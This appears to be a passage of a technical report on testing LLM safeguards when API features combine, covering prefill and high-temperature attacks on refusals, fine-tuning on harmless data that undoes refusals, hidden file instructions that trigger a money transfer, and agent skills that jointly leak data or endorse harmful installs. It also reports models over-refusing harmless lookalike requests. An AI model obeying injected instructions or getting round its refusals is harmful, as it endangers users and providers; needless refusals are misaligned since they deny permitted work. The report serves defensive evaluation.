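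### Refusals after a prefilled opening

A lock is fail-open if a power cut leaves it unlocked and fail-closed if a power cut leaves it locked. Coalson and Hong (2026) argue in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* that trained refusal usually fails open because it depends too heavily on one internal pattern. They estimate this pattern by comparing the model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests. In Llama3-8B, removing it raised compliance with harmful requests from 2.5% to 92%.

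Their remedy is to train the model to refuse in several independent ways. In each round they find a pattern whose removal disables refusal, block it along with all the earlier ones, and train the model to refuse without them. They also train the model to answer harmless requests much as it did before. They ran ten rounds on each of five open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. Afterwards, Llama3-8B complied with only 1% of harmful requests when all ten patterns were blocked at once.

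The main tests used six kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts designed to get around refusals. Average harmful compliance fell from about 28% to 1.6%. In a side test of prefill, Coalson and Hong started the replies to 200 harmful requests with compliant openings of varying length and let the model continue. Averaged over the models and lengths, harmful compliance fell from 49.6% to 21.7%.

Compliance rates varied widely around the 21.7% average. Two Gemma models and Qwen2.5-14B complied with at most 5.5% of the requests, while Llama3-8B still complied with 83.5% to 87.5%. Llama3-8B alone accounts for about 17 of the 21.7 percentage points, and the other four models average roughly 6%, so a provider needs to check the figure for the model it sells.

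Llama3-8B had also done best of the five against the six jailbreaks, at 0.5%, so a model's resistance to hostile prompts is a poor guide to its resistance to prefill. The training examples all began with a refusal, so the model was never trained to refuse partway through a reply. This may partly explain its result, but the same training worked well on three other models. Coalson and Hong conclude that some models may also need training on prefilled replies.

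The prefill test compared each model only with its original version, so it doesn't show whether other defences would do better, including one that already trains on prefilled replies. An automated classifier judged which replies were harmful. The team didn't test models trained to reason before answering, whose refusals may rely on different internal mechanisms.

### Refusals at high temperature

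Temperature can weaken a refusal without blocking any token. Suppose a model is choosing between one token that opens a refusal and one that opens an answer, and at temperature 1 the refusal has a 99% chance. The odds are 99 to 1. Because temperature divides the scores, a temperature of 2 takes the square root of the odds:

√99 ≈ 9.95

The chance of refusal falls to 90.9%. If a person asks ten times, the chance that at least one reply begins as an answer rises from about 10% to 62%.

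Howard and colleagues measured how temperature affects refusals in seven open models, using 2,650 requests, about half of which a model should refuse. They recorded each model's reply under greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, and then sampled ten replies to each request at temperature 2. When a model refused a request under greedy decoding, on average 91.9% of its sampled replies were also refusals. But 14.5% to 38.2% of these requests, depending on the model, got at least one coherent reply that wasn't a refusal.

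Refusal-gated decoding, the team's defence, starts every reply with greedy decoding and compares the first few tokens with a list of known refusal openings. If they match, greedy decoding continues and the user gets the refusal. If they stop matching, the system discards them and samples the reply at the developer's chosen temperature. The defence raised the average share of preserved refusals to 98.3%. The share of refused requests with at least one non-refusal in ten samples fell to between 1.5% and 11.9%.

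For requests that the model answers, the defence added 2.2% to 4.3% to the median response time, whereas writing a full greedy reply first nearly doubled it. At least 98.1% of those requests still went through ordinary sampling, so developers who want varied text would rarely notice the defence.

The method preserves only the refusals the model already gives under greedy decoding, including needless ones. It adds no protection where the greedy reply is harmful. It also depends on the list of openings. For Qwen2.5-7B, the check missed about 20% of the greedy refusals, but most of the sampled replies to those requests were refusals anyway, so the overall loss was 4.3%. A provider that adopted the method would need to add it to the inventory, because it assumes that no other feature has written or restricted the opening.

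### How providers return a refusal

A refusal that survives these controls still has to reach the developer's software in a form that the software recognises. Providers handle this differently.

When a refusal overrides the schema, Anthropic's API returns HTTP status 200 (success) and charges for the tokens generated. It also sets the stop reason, a separate field that records why the reply ended, to "refusal", so a program can detect the refusal without interpreting the text.

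The grammar doesn't restrict thinking, so the model can consider whether to refuse before the schema takes effect. The grammar doesn't cover tool calls either, so testing refusals under a reply schema doesn't show how the model behaves when it should decline to call a tool.

When one of Claude's safety classifiers declines a request, the response has the same stop reason, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*. One of Anthropic's example refusals has no content. When a reply is streamed, or sent piece by piece, the refusal can follow partial text, as Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* shows. The developer's software should probably discard that text.

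OpenAI's separate refusal field becomes a labelled content item in the newer Responses interface. Different signals mark replies that a content filter interrupted and replies that reached the token limit. At launch, OpenAI told developers to expect a reply to match the schema only if the model did not refuse and the reply was not interrupted early.

OpenAI's signal covers safety refusals, but a model may need to decline for other reasons. OpenAI warns that the model always tries to follow the schema and may invent values when the input is unrelated to the schema. If a customer sends the kitchenware shop a poem, the model may make up an order number. OpenAI suggests telling the model to return empty values then.

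Google's documentation concentrates on filters. When a safety filter blocks content in the Interactions API, the API returns an HTTP 400 error and none of the blocked content, according to Google's *Safety settings*. Google's older interface reported blocks in response fields instead, so developers who switch interfaces also have to change how their software detects blocks. The adjustable filters are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models, so safety depends more on the model's own refusals and on filters that developers can't adjust.

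Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* describes the filters as a barrier that doesn't directly influence the model's behaviour, so a filter block is not a refusal by the model. In its guide to structured outputs, Google tells developers to validate the values and handle replies that fit the schema but are wrong, but it appears to describe no equivalent of OpenAI's refusal field. A Gemini model may therefore have to refuse inside one of the schema's fields, where the refusal looks like data. Google lets a schema offer alternative forms for the reply, so a developer could add one for "unable to answer", much like the extra option in the multiple-choice study.

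| Provider | Model refuses under a schema | Filter or classifier intervenes | Mistake the developer's software could make |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Success status, stop reason "refusal" | Success status, same stop reason, policy area | Treating a success status as proof of valid data |
| OpenAI | Refusal field or item | Content-filter signal, possibly partial data | Reading the data without checking the signals |
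| Google (Interactions API) | No refusal field in the guide | Error status 400, no content | Storing a refusal as data, or treating a block as a technical fault |

### Requests and configurations

Prefill, a schema and a non-default temperature can each be on or off, which gives eight configurations. Anthropic's API doesn't allow prefill with JSON outputs, which rules out two of them, and its newest models no longer accept prefill at all. The reviewer should send the same requests to the same model version in every permitted configuration, and repeat them often enough to detect rare failures.

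The schema should resemble one that customers use, since an artificial one might make refusing unusually hard or easy. Two versions are worth testing, one with a field or value for declining and one without. If the model's refusals persist only with the first version, the provider can't rely on developers to include that field or value unless it requires them to. The multiple-choice results are also a reason to use harmful requests from more than one source.

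The test should include harmless requests, because a model that refused everything would pass a test made up only of harmful ones. Some should be ordinary tasks, and others should resemble harmful requests without being harmful. Coalson and Hong used 50 of the second kind. Average compliance with these across their five models fell from 92.4% to 79.6% after the training. Llama2-7B's compliance fell from 72% to 46%.

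When Chen and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to refuse harmful multiple-choice questions, the model learned to refuse harmless ones too. They then trained it on 210 harmful and 210 harmless questions in the same format. Compliance on 60 new harmful questions fell from 65% to zero, and the model refused none of 60 harmless ones. With only 60 harmful questions, the true compliance rate could still be nearly 5%.

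### Recording refusals separately

A test script that sorts replies into "valid" and "invalid" doesn't show whether a refusal was left intact, because a correct refusal may break the schema and a harmful reply may match it. The reviewer therefore needs to record the safety result separately from how the software should handle the reply.

| What came back | Safety result | What the software should do |
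|---|---|---|
| Refusal with the provider's signal | Refused | Store no data |
| Refusal written in an ordinary field | Refused | Store no data, though this is hard to detect |
| Harmful content, even if a refusal follows | Failed | Discard all of it |
| Block by a filter or classifier | Blocked, trained refusal not tested | Store no data |
| Incoherent text | Neither a refusal nor compliance | Reject the reply |
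| Reply cut off at the token limit | Not tested, unless already harmful | Reject the reply |
| Error caused by incompatible settings | Not tested | Report the fault |

Filter blocks need their own row because they can hide a weakened refusal. If a schema makes the model comply more often but a classifier catches every case, the service as a whole is still safe, but the provider should know that safety now depends on the classifier. The script should also record which model answered. Anthropic lets developers name a fallback model that automatically retries a refused request, so the final answer may come from a model the reviewer didn't mean to test.

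In an invented example, 300 harmful requests sent with a schema produce 268 signalled refusals, 16 refusals written in ordinary fields, 6 harmful replies and 10 errors caused by settings. A script that checks only for the refusal signal would report 32 failures, or 10.7%. Excluding the errors, the actual rate of harmful compliance is 6 out of 290, or 2.1%. The 16 refusals in ordinary fields could each put false data into a customer's records, though they are not safety failures by the model.

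Finding those 16 takes some judgement. Matching the opening words won't work if the refusal is inside a data field or comes after a prefilled opening. Refusal-gated decoding also missed some refusals, which shows that lists of phrases are incomplete even for ordinary replies. Howard and colleagues took the majority verdict of three judging models and didn't count incoherent replies as preserved refusals. Chen and colleagues had one model judge each reply with three differently worded instructions, and people settled any disagreements. Either method should be more reliable than a list of phrases, but the reviewer still needs to check a sample by hand.

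### Checking the software that receives the reply

Suppose the model declines to process a customer's message about the dented pot because the customer has added something abusive. The shop's program expects an order number, a fault and the remedy wanted. If it copies the refusal into the "fault" field, an employee will see the model's refusal recorded as the customer's complaint. If it also treats a missing remedy as a request for a replacement, the shop will send out a new pot without anyone having approved it.

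The developer can test for this without sending harmful requests by feeding the program made-up responses in the provider's format. These responses should include a refusal marked as such, a refusal with no content, a partial reply that ends in a refusal, a reply cut off at the token limit and an error from a safety filter. In each case the program should store nothing as customer data, trigger no action and pass the message to a person. It should not resend a blocked request indefinitely as if the network had failed.

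LangChain, a library for building applications on language models, has a test of this kind for OpenAI's Responses API. In a copy of the code on Supermodel Tools, the test uses a made-up response containing a refusal and passes only if the library raises a specific refusal error instead of returning data. The schema has a single numeric field, though according to a comment in the code, the schema doesn't matter.

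## Testing fine-tuned models and combinations of tools

All the tests described so far assume that customers run the model the provider tested. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the earlier results are for a different model. Any behavior that depends on the weights may change, including how often the model refuses under a schema, after a prefilled opening or with every feature off. The provider's ordinary software stays the same, so a mask still blocks the same tokens and a cached schema still expires on time. The reviewer can therefore keep the results for these fixed rules but needs new ones for refusals and the model's use of tools.

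Repeating the full seven-configuration plan for every customer's tuned model would take 2,093 requests per model, or about 2.1 million for 1,000 models. Some unsafe models would still pass. If each of the 1,000 had a failure rate of 1%, about 50 would complete a 299-run test of one configuration with no failures.

One fine-tuning job can also produce several models. According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, OpenAI saves a checkpoint, or full copy of the model, after each pass through the training data, and customers can use the last three. They can also start a new job from a model they have already tuned. A test of the final copy doesn't cover the two earlier ones or any models produced by later jobs.

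*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) examined 150 checkpoints, fine-tuned from two base models on two datasets, to test whether safety measurements stay the same when only minor details change, such as the random seed or the number of passes through the data. Fine-tuning lowered safety and made the evaluations less consistent. A provider should therefore test the exact checkpoint that the customer will use, because a good result from a nearly identical fine-tuning job may not apply to it.

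### The 2023 tests of GPT-4

Much of the early evidence concerns two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2024) describes a study in which fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples, at a cost of less than $0.20, made it comply with a wide range of harmful requests. Fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used datasets also weakened its safeguards to some extent, so customers could weaken them by accident.

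Pelrine, Taufeeque and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs*, tested three features that OpenAI had recently added or revised: fine-tuning, function calling (another name for tool calling) and retrieval, which finds relevant passages in uploaded documents. OpenAI screened the training data for GPT-4. The screening rejected openly harmful datasets but accepted every harmless one. The team then sent the tuned models 520 harmful requests, worded to encourage an answer, and had an untuned GPT-4 score the replies. These are the shares of replies with the worst possible score:

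| Training data | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 63.7% |
| Harmless dataset A | 1.3% | 87.1% |
| Harmless dataset B | 34.4% | 54.8% |
| Both A and B | 80.8% | 90.0% |
| Harmless dataset C | 71.2% | 78.5% |

Dataset C had only 100 examples, all with answers labelled safe, yet it undid most of GPT-4's refusals. Dataset A had almost no effect on GPT-4 alone but a large one in combination with B. The interaction effect is 45.9 percentage points:

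80.8 − 1.3 − 34.4 + 0.8 = 45.9

Training on Dataset B alone would push harmful replies above any sensible limit, so this pair doesn't meet the strict definition of a feature interaction. But a provider that judged each training job separately would still have badly underestimated the result of running both.

Dataset B also affected the two models differently, making GPT-4 much more harmful and GPT-3.5 somewhat less so. A dataset that is safe for one base model may therefore be unsafe for its successor.

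The wording of the test requests mattered too. The model tuned on both datasets gave the most harmful kind of reply 3.5% of the time with plain wording and 80.8% of the time with the encouraging wording. The untuned GPT-4 consistently refused even with the encouraging wording. A provider that tested the tuned model only with plain requests would have missed nearly all of the damage.

### Which of the findings are interactions

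Pelrine and colleagues present their results as vulnerabilities in three new features and don't separate interactions from other faults. The classification below is new.

| Finding | What it takes | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless training data weakens refusals | Fine-tuning and trained refusal | Interaction with a safeguard |
| The model learns false claims or unsafe links from bad examples | Fine-tuning | Weakness of one feature |
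| The assistant reveals its function descriptions and accepts unchecked inputs | Function calling | Weakness of one feature |
| Instructions hidden in a file distort its summary | Retrieval | Weakness of one feature |
| Instructions hidden in a file trigger a money transfer | Retrieval and function calling | Interaction between API features |

Fine-tuning conflicts with trained refusal in the same way prefill does. It gives customers a model that follows their examples, as promised, but it does this by changing the weights, and refusal training depends on the assumption that nobody changes them afterwards.

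Fine-tuning is meant to make a model learn from its examples, so when a model learns false claims this way, the fault lies in accepting the data. OpenAI's screening missed the false examples because the researchers had mixed them with many more harmless ones. The false examples biased the model against a public figure even though they made up less than 1% of the data. Better screening might catch such data without changes to the other features.

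The money transfer is the clearest interaction. When a user asked the assistant to summarise a file, it followed instructions hidden in the file and called a function that transfers money. The assistant needed retrieval to read the stranger's file and function calling to move the money, though with retrieval alone it could still have misled the user. The kitchenware shop runs the same risk if it lets an assistant read customers' emails and issue refunds. Pelrine and colleagues report this as a demonstration, without a success rate, so it shows that the failure was possible but not how often it would happen.

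The team also tried to get around refusals by testing whether GPT-4 gave more weight to function results and retrieved documents than to the user's messages, but the attempt failed. Pelrine and colleagues still recommend repeating the test on later models, because training a model to use these features could introduce this weakness.

### Which endpoints are still open

The products tested in the 2023 study are no longer available. OpenAI set 26 August 2026 as the shutdown date for the Assistants API, through which the team tested functions and retrieval, and 23 October for the fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The study showed that fine-tuning on harmless data could undo refusals in those models, but its percentages don't give a rate for any current model.

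OpenAI has also been closing its fine-tuning service in stages. On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting organisations that had never run a fine-tuning job, and on 2 July it excluded those that hadn't used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. OpenAI listed three GPT-4.1 models for supervised fine-tuning, in which the customer supplies examples of correct replies. The smallest was due to shut down in October, which would leave two for the remaining customers. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes a second method, in which the customer supplies a program that scores the model's answers. This method worked only with o4-mini, which was also due to shut down in October.

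Closing a fine-tuning endpoint doesn't withdraw the models customers have already made, and customers can still combine these models with any other features the base model supports. OpenAI tells customers to set up evaluations before fine-tuning, but it scheduled its own evaluation platform to shut down on 30 November 2026 and directs them to Promptfoo, a separate testing tool.

Other companies still offer fine-tuning. Microsoft documented it for its Foundry platform in May 2026. According to a blog post by the software company Tessl (2026), business customers can also tune Google's Gemini through Vertex AI and Anthropic's Claude through Amazon Bedrock. The post is less reliable than the providers' own documentation, but either service alone would allow the problem to continue after OpenAI stops offering fine-tuning.

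### Screening the data and testing the result

Microsoft has described two checks on fine-tuning, one before training and one after. The first automatically screens the training data. If it finds harmful content above a set severity, the job fails and the customer receives a list of the categories involved. The second tests the trained model for harmful responses before the customer can deploy it. The second check matters more when the training data looks harmless, because such data can still make a model stop refusing harmful requests, and screening can't detect this if no individual example reveals it.

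OpenAI's *Safety checks* likewise says that OpenAI runs safety checks on all fine-tuned models. Customers' complaints suggest how these checks have worked in practice. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer quotes a message saying that too many examples in a training file violated OpenAI's policies. OpenAI's public moderation model had flagged nothing in the file, and it had been accepted for GPT-3.5. In another thread, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a developer reports that the same dataset and settings produced a model that passed and, later, one that failed. A reply says that OpenAI had released an update to stop this from happening again.

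These are individual reports, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the checks were wrong or had correctly become stricter. When the verdict changes but the data and settings have not, the cause may be randomness in training, randomness in the test or a new version of the test. A provider needs to record the test version with each result to tell these apart.

OpenAI also limits access after deployment. For GPT-5 and later models, it sorts requests by risk and sends an error and a warning to organisations that repeatedly make high-risk ones. If they continue, usually for more than seven days, it cuts off their access to GPT-5. It can also block an individual user if the developer supplies an identifier for each one, which OpenAI recommends but doesn't require. Because these controls respond to what people ask, they could in principle catch misuse of a tuned model that no longer refuses.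 But OpenAI describes them for GPT-5 onwards, and customers can still run tuned versions of older models, such as GPT-4.1, so a reviewer should check that the controls cover a tuned model before counting them as a safeguard.

Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning*, tried to combine the two kinds of check. They gave an AI agent the training data, the original model and the tuned model, and asked it to score the job's risk. They tested the agent on eight strong attacks and report that it can detect harmful fine-tuning before deployment. An agent that can question both models is more likely to notice changes in behaviour that the data alone would not reveal.

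Fine-tuned models will probably still need testing even if their training data is screened more strictly. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (2026), Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

### Testing every route to the model

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) describes how Google DeepMind plans to prevent severe harm from very capable AI systems. It lists three ways someone might gain access to a dangerous capability: sending requests to the ordinary API, using a fine-tuning endpoint to weaken the safeguards and then querying the tuned model, or stealing the weights and bypassing the API. Google DeepMind plans to test the safeguards against all three, because strong refusals on the ordinary API are of little use if anyone can remove them by fine-tuning.

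The test starts from a written argument for why the safeguards are sufficient. The testers pick out the key assumptions, look for cases where each one fails, and decide whether the argument still holds. This is much like working through the safety assumptions in an inventory. For example, an argument based on a 0.5% rate of harmful compliance depends on the assumption that customers use the weights on which that rate was measured. A fine-tuning endpoint makes that assumption false, and the reviewer can see this before running any tests.

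Because an attacker may work harder than the testers, Shah and colleagues suggest giving the testers an advantage, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or a weakened version of them. They also recommend that the testers be independent of the people who built the safeguards, so the two groups are less likely to overlook the same things.

They consider fine-tuning harder to monitor than ordinary requests, since the range of possible attacks is wider and even harmless-looking datasets can remove safeguards. Besides accepting or rejecting a dataset, a provider can mix in examples of safe behaviour, constrain the training to avoid the weight changes that most affect safety, or have an internal team run the job and test the model before handing it over. Using an internal team is probably the most reliable option, but it would be slow for a service with thousands of customers.

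The plan is less helpful on how much testing is enough. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that methods for turning such tests into a number for deciding whether to release a system are underdeveloped. They also say little about combinations of API features. Customers can still use a fine-tuned model with a schema, a high temperature or a set of tools, so all the feature combinations possible with the ordinary model are possible with the fine-tuned one too.

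A provider with many tuned models could retest each one in just two configurations: with all optional features off, and with the permitted combination that came closest to failing on the base model. At 299 requests each, that takes 598 requests per model instead of 2,093. These two tests would miss a new weakness that tuning created in another configuration, so the provider should also run the full plan on a random sample of tuned models.

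### Capability union

Tools raise a similar problem, because a developer can use them to change what a model can do without changing its weights. Suppose the kitchenware shop has one tool that reads customers' records and another that sends messages to a courier. A reviewer who forbids any single tool from both reading private data and sending data out would approve both tools. But the assistant has access to both, so it can copy a customer's record into a message to the courier.

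An assistant can do everything that any of its tools can do, so two tools can together give it a forbidden combination of capabilities that neither provides alone. For example, an assistant may be forbidden from having both the ability to read private data and the ability to send data out, but it gains both if one tool reads private data and another sends data out.

This check needs no model or test requests. It shows that a leak is possible, but not whether the assistant would ever cause one.

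### How common the combinations are

*When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) measured how often capability union occurs among agent skills, which are packages of instructions, reference material and sometimes scripts that a user installs to extend an AI agent. The team built SkillReact, a system that assigns each skill some of eight capabilities, such as reading files, sending data over the network or starting programs, and applied it to 1,520 skills from ClawHub, a public registry. SkillReact then compares the assigned capabilities with ten forbidden patterns, each a set of two or three capabilities.

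More than half of the skills, 869, matched a forbidden pattern alone. The team set those aside and formed every possible pair of the remaining 651:

651 × 650 / 2 = 211,575

The study's main figures use three different units, which are easy to confuse:

| Figure | Unit | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 651 of 1,520 (42.8%) | Skills | Match no forbidden pattern alone |
| 47,075 of 211,575 (22.25%) | Pairs of passing skills | Match at least one pattern together |
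| 78,878 | Pair-pattern hits | Each pattern that a pair matches counts once |
| 18.2% | Pair-pattern hits | Estimated share that are real risks |
| About 4% | Pairs of passing skills | Rough estimate of the share with a real risk |

The 18.2% is therefore the share of reviewed SkillReact hits that people judged to be real, not a share of skills or pairs. At that rate, about 14,400 of the 78,878 hits would be real. If each of those belonged to a different pair, 6.8% of all pairs would carry a real risk. The actual share is probably lower because one pair can have several real hits. The 4% estimate assumes that a pair's hits are either all real or all false.

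The false alarms arise because SkillReact identifies capabilities by looking for fixed text patterns in a skill's code and description. A sentence saying that a skill needs no API keys may therefore count as evidence that it handles them. The team compared SkillReact's labels for 50 skills with those from a language model. Average agreement was 0.17, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was only 0.03 for reading files, which is half of the most common combination, reading files and sending data out. Only two of the 20 sampled hits for this combination were real.

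To estimate the 18.2%, the team sampled 20 hits for each of the ten patterns and weighted the results by how common each pattern was. The 95% confidence interval runs from 11.3% to 27.4%. Two language models judged every hit, and one person made the final decision after seeing their verdicts. That person never overruled the models when they agreed. Another judge who had not seen the verdicts might have reached a different figure.

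The percentages also count every possible pair of skills in the registry equally, whether or not anyone has installed both, so the share of users at risk could be higher or lower.

Checking skills singly and in pairs is enough to flag any larger set that matches a pattern on SkillReact's list, even though pairwise testing can miss faults that need three or more features. Every three-capability pattern on the list contains a forbidden pattern of two capabilities. Any set of skills that matches a pattern therefore includes one skill that provides both of those capabilities or two skills that together provide them, and that skill or pair will already have raised an alarm. This would no longer be true if the list included a set of three capabilities that were harmless two at a time.

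### Whether the models use the capabilities

Wang and colleagues then tested whether models would act on some of the flagged combinations. In the main test, they gave models the text of two real skills and directly asked them to take a harmful action, downloading and running a program. They recorded the commands the models issued, but not whether a download succeeded.

Claude Haiku 4.5 began the action in all 39 trials and issued both steps in 36. In a stricter repeat with nine trials per model, Haiku issued both steps every time. Claude Opus 4.7 issued only the download in eight trials and refused once, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 always refused. The team also sent the request to six models from other companies, without giving them any tools, and judged their text replies. Three complied fully in all nine trials, and the most resistant did so in one.

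Even these differences depend on the test. In an earlier experiment, the team described pairs of capabilities in the abstract instead of supplying real skills. Sonnet 4.6 issued forbidden tool calls in 10 of 27 trials and Haiku 4.5 in 4, the reverse of their order in the later experiment. Hidden instructions, as opposed to open requests, produced no forbidden calls in 27 trials. A reviewer who saw only one of these experiments could easily have misjudged which model was safer.

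The most informative experiment was a control. Using the six models from other companies, the team kept the harmful request the same and changed only the skills in the system prompt:

| Skills in the prompt | Replies that complied |
|---|---|
| None | 17 of 18 |
| One skill from the flagged pair | 12 of 18 |
| The other skill from the pair | 11 of 18 |
| An unrelated pair | 12 of 18 |
| The flagged pair | 11 of 18 |

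The models complied most often when no skills were installed. They complied no more often with the flagged pair than with an unrelated pair, so the experiment does not support the claim that the combination caused the harmful replies. Wang and colleagues accept this and attribute the results to the explicit request and the model's disposition.

The interaction effect would be misleading here. It is 11 − 12 − 11 + 17 = 5 eighteenths, or about 28 percentage points, which looks substantial. But it is positive only because each skill alone lowered compliance and adding the second barely lowered it further. With 18 replies per row, the margin of error is also about 40 points. A reviewer should always look at the four rates as well as the effect.

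The control is not evidence against the basic idea of capability union, because the skills never determined what the models could do. The six models had no tools in any condition, and in the Claude trials every model could run commands whichever skills its prompt described. An experiment on capability would have to let the model read files only through one skill and send data only through the other. The leak would then be possible only with both skills installed, and the model's behaviour would determine how often it happened.

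### What passes from one skill to the next

In *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, Xie, Du and colleagues (2026) use the term Skill Composition Risk for harm that arises when one skill's output influences what the agent does with another. They tested for it in simulated environments and counted a trial as harmful only if something in the environment changed, not if the model only talked about a harmful action.

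They ran three sets of tests. In one, a skill finds a target, such as a file or device, and another skill can act on it. In another, a skill that looks like a security reviewer endorses a harmful skill, and the agent decides whether to install it. In the last, the agent has to approve or reject a risky request after reading advice that does not authorise it. Five models took all three:

| Model | Harmful action with both skills | Harmful installation after endorsement | Risky approvals, without and with advice |
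|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 100.0% | 8.7%, 13.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.3% | 25.2% | 2.0%, 17.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.4% | 96.5% | 9.5%, 7.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 30.0% | 97.8% | 10.0%, 35.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 75.5% | 100.0% | 19.4%, 47.3% |

Opus 4.5 never completed the harmful action with both skills, but it installed the harmful skill every time after an endorsement. A single score for resistance to bad combinations would hide this difference.

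In the target-finding tests, the rate of harmful actions across nine models averaged 33.6% with both skills, compared with 0% for the finding skill alone and 1.4% for the acting skill alone. The near-zero rates are weak evidence that either skill was safe alone, because a trial counted as harmful only if one skill found a target and the other acted on that same target, which a single skill could hardly do. The differences between models are more informative, since the rate with both skills ranged from 0% for Opus 4.5 to 91.5% for DeepSeek-V4.

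The endorsement tests make a better comparison, because the agent faced the same installation decision with and without the endorsement. Harmful installations rose from an average of 1.1% to 83.9%, so the endorsement caused most of them. These tests don't show whether the endorsement had to come from a skill. The same words in an email or on a web page might have worked as well.

In the approval tests, the strongest advice raised the average across ten models from 15.7% to 34.0%. Related background information raised it to 27.0% without advice from another skill, so more than half of the increase didn't require a combination of skills.

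The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest, because they tested different things. In Wang and colleagues' control, the models only read descriptions of the skills, and nothing passed from one skill to the other. In Xie and colleagues' tests, the output of one skill often became the input to the next decision. Together they suggest that installing two skills does little by itself to make a model misbehave, but that passing a target or an endorsement between them can make misbehavior much more likely. Neither study shows how often this happens in normal use, because Xie and colleagues built their cases to contain a harmful path and Wang and colleagues asked for the harmful action outright.

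### From skills to API tools

Skills resemble API tools, but a skill adds instructions to the model's context and may include scripts, and SkillReact assumes that all of a user's skills share one environment. An API tool is usually a single named function with defined inputs, and the developer's software or the provider's servers can check each call before running it. Isolating tools can also prevent data from passing between them. The 22.25% and 18.2% figures therefore don't apply to API tools. The capability check does apply, and is likely to be more accurate for them because developers know what their own functions can do.

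To test the shop's two tools, the reviewer can borrow from both studies. The test compares the results with both tools, each tool alone, and neither. It should include ordinary requests, such as asking when a replacement pot will arrive, because a leak may not require bad intent. The records should be fictitious and contain a distinctive code. If that code appears in an outgoing message to somebody who has no right to it, the test has found a leak, even if the model's reply to the customer is polite and correct.

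The reviewer should run the tools in a closed test environment and log what each one returned and what the next one received. A trial in which the model never opened the customer's record counts as "not tested". A low leak rate is weaker evidence of safety if the model failed to complete the task, so the log should also show whether the customer got an answer.

These results no longer apply if the developer fine-tunes the model. OpenAI's service accepts examples of function calls as training data, so a customer can train a model to call its tools more readily. A shop that tuned its assistant on hundreds of quick, successful refunds might make it faster but also less likely to stop and ask. The tools' capabilities would be the same, so the capability check would give the same result. Only a new test of the tuned model with both tools connected could reveal the change in behavior.

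## Restricting a harmful combination and weighing the cost

When a combination of features fails its tests, the provider has to decide what to do about it. In 1993 Cameron and Velthuijsen divided the telephone industry's work on feature interaction into avoidance (designing the system so that conflicts can't arise), detection (finding conflicts) and resolution (deciding how the system should handle them). These categories overlap. If a reviewer detects a bad pair of features before release and the API then rejects that pair, customers never encounter the conflict, so from their side it has been avoided.

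### Removing, forbidding, ranking and isolating

Removing a feature is the most thorough remedy because it also prevents the feature's undiscovered interactions. But everyone who used the feature loses it, including people who never combined it with anything, and the replacement may not suit them all. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, no longer lets developers force the model to call a tool. OpenRouter, a company that passes developers' requests to many providers, explains that when a model always thinks first, a forced call makes it skip the thinking and put its reasoning in the tool's inputs. Anthropic suggests naming the tool in the instructions instead and making it strict, so that its inputs still match the schema. Customers who manage their own encryption keys can't use strict tools on the Fable models, so they have to rely on the instruction alone.

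A provider can forbid a combination of features and still offer each one separately. Anthropic did this with prefill and extended thinking, an earlier form of its reasoning feature. Since July 2026, it has also rejected requests to Claude Opus 5 that turn thinking off and set effort, which controls how much work the model does, to either of its two highest levels. Anthropic gives no safety reason for either rule, but a safety rule could work the same way. Such a rule is easy to enforce only when both settings are in the same request. If one feature acts on the first request and the other on the second, the provider has to link the two requests.

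A priority rule lets developers use both features but sets in advance which one gives way, as when a refusal overrides a schema. Kästner and colleagues give the example of disabling the cooling while the heater is running. A related remedy is to fix the order in which features act. For instance, running the smiley plugin last would protect the weather tag in the blog post. Priority suits refusals because a justified refusal matters more than any customer's data format. It works less well for call waiting and call forwarding, since a subscriber may reasonably want either.

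Isolation stops features from affecting each other. Android apps, for example, mostly can't read each other's files or screens. Kästner and colleagues point out that people rarely want full isolation, so designers usually leave a few controlled channels open. The kitchenware shop could have one assistant read the emails without access to the refund tool. That assistant would pass only an order number and one of four fault codes to a second assistant, which can issue refunds but never sees the emails. A stranger's instructions can't reach the second assistant, because neither field has room for them. The stranger can still lie about the fault, so the shop also needs a limit on refunds.

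Isolation can have its own side effects. In Anthropic's managed agent service, customers can list the sites that an agent's sandbox, the closed environment where it runs programs, may contact. In October 2026 Anthropic applied the same list to the agent's web search and web fetch tools. This stops the tools from reaching sites that the sandbox can't. But a customer who adds a site so that the fetch tool can read it now also gives the sandbox access to that site.

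### Resolving conflicts at run time

All these remedies work best when somebody has already found the conflict. Kästner and colleagues think the most powerful strategy is probably to prepare for undiscovered interactions by giving the system a default rule for resolving them while it runs. Their example is a rule from Bocovich and Atlee (2014) that sets a car's speed to the lowest that any feature requests. If cruise control requests 100 km/h, the map feature requests 80 because of a speed limit, and emergency braking requests 0, the car stops. With 12 features that set the speed, this rule replaces 66 decisions about pairs, and it also covers a thirteenth feature added later.

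When two settings conflict and one is clearly stricter, an API can apply the stricter one. Since October 2026, agents in Anthropic's managed agent service have been able to fetch a web page only if both the organisation's list of permitted sites and the individual agent's list allow its address.

"The strictest wins" becomes expensive as restrictions accumulate. Suppose each filter wrongly blocks 2% of harmless requests, independently of the others, and the API blocks a request if any filter objects. Two filters would wrongly block 4% of harmless requests and ten would block 18%:

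1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.18

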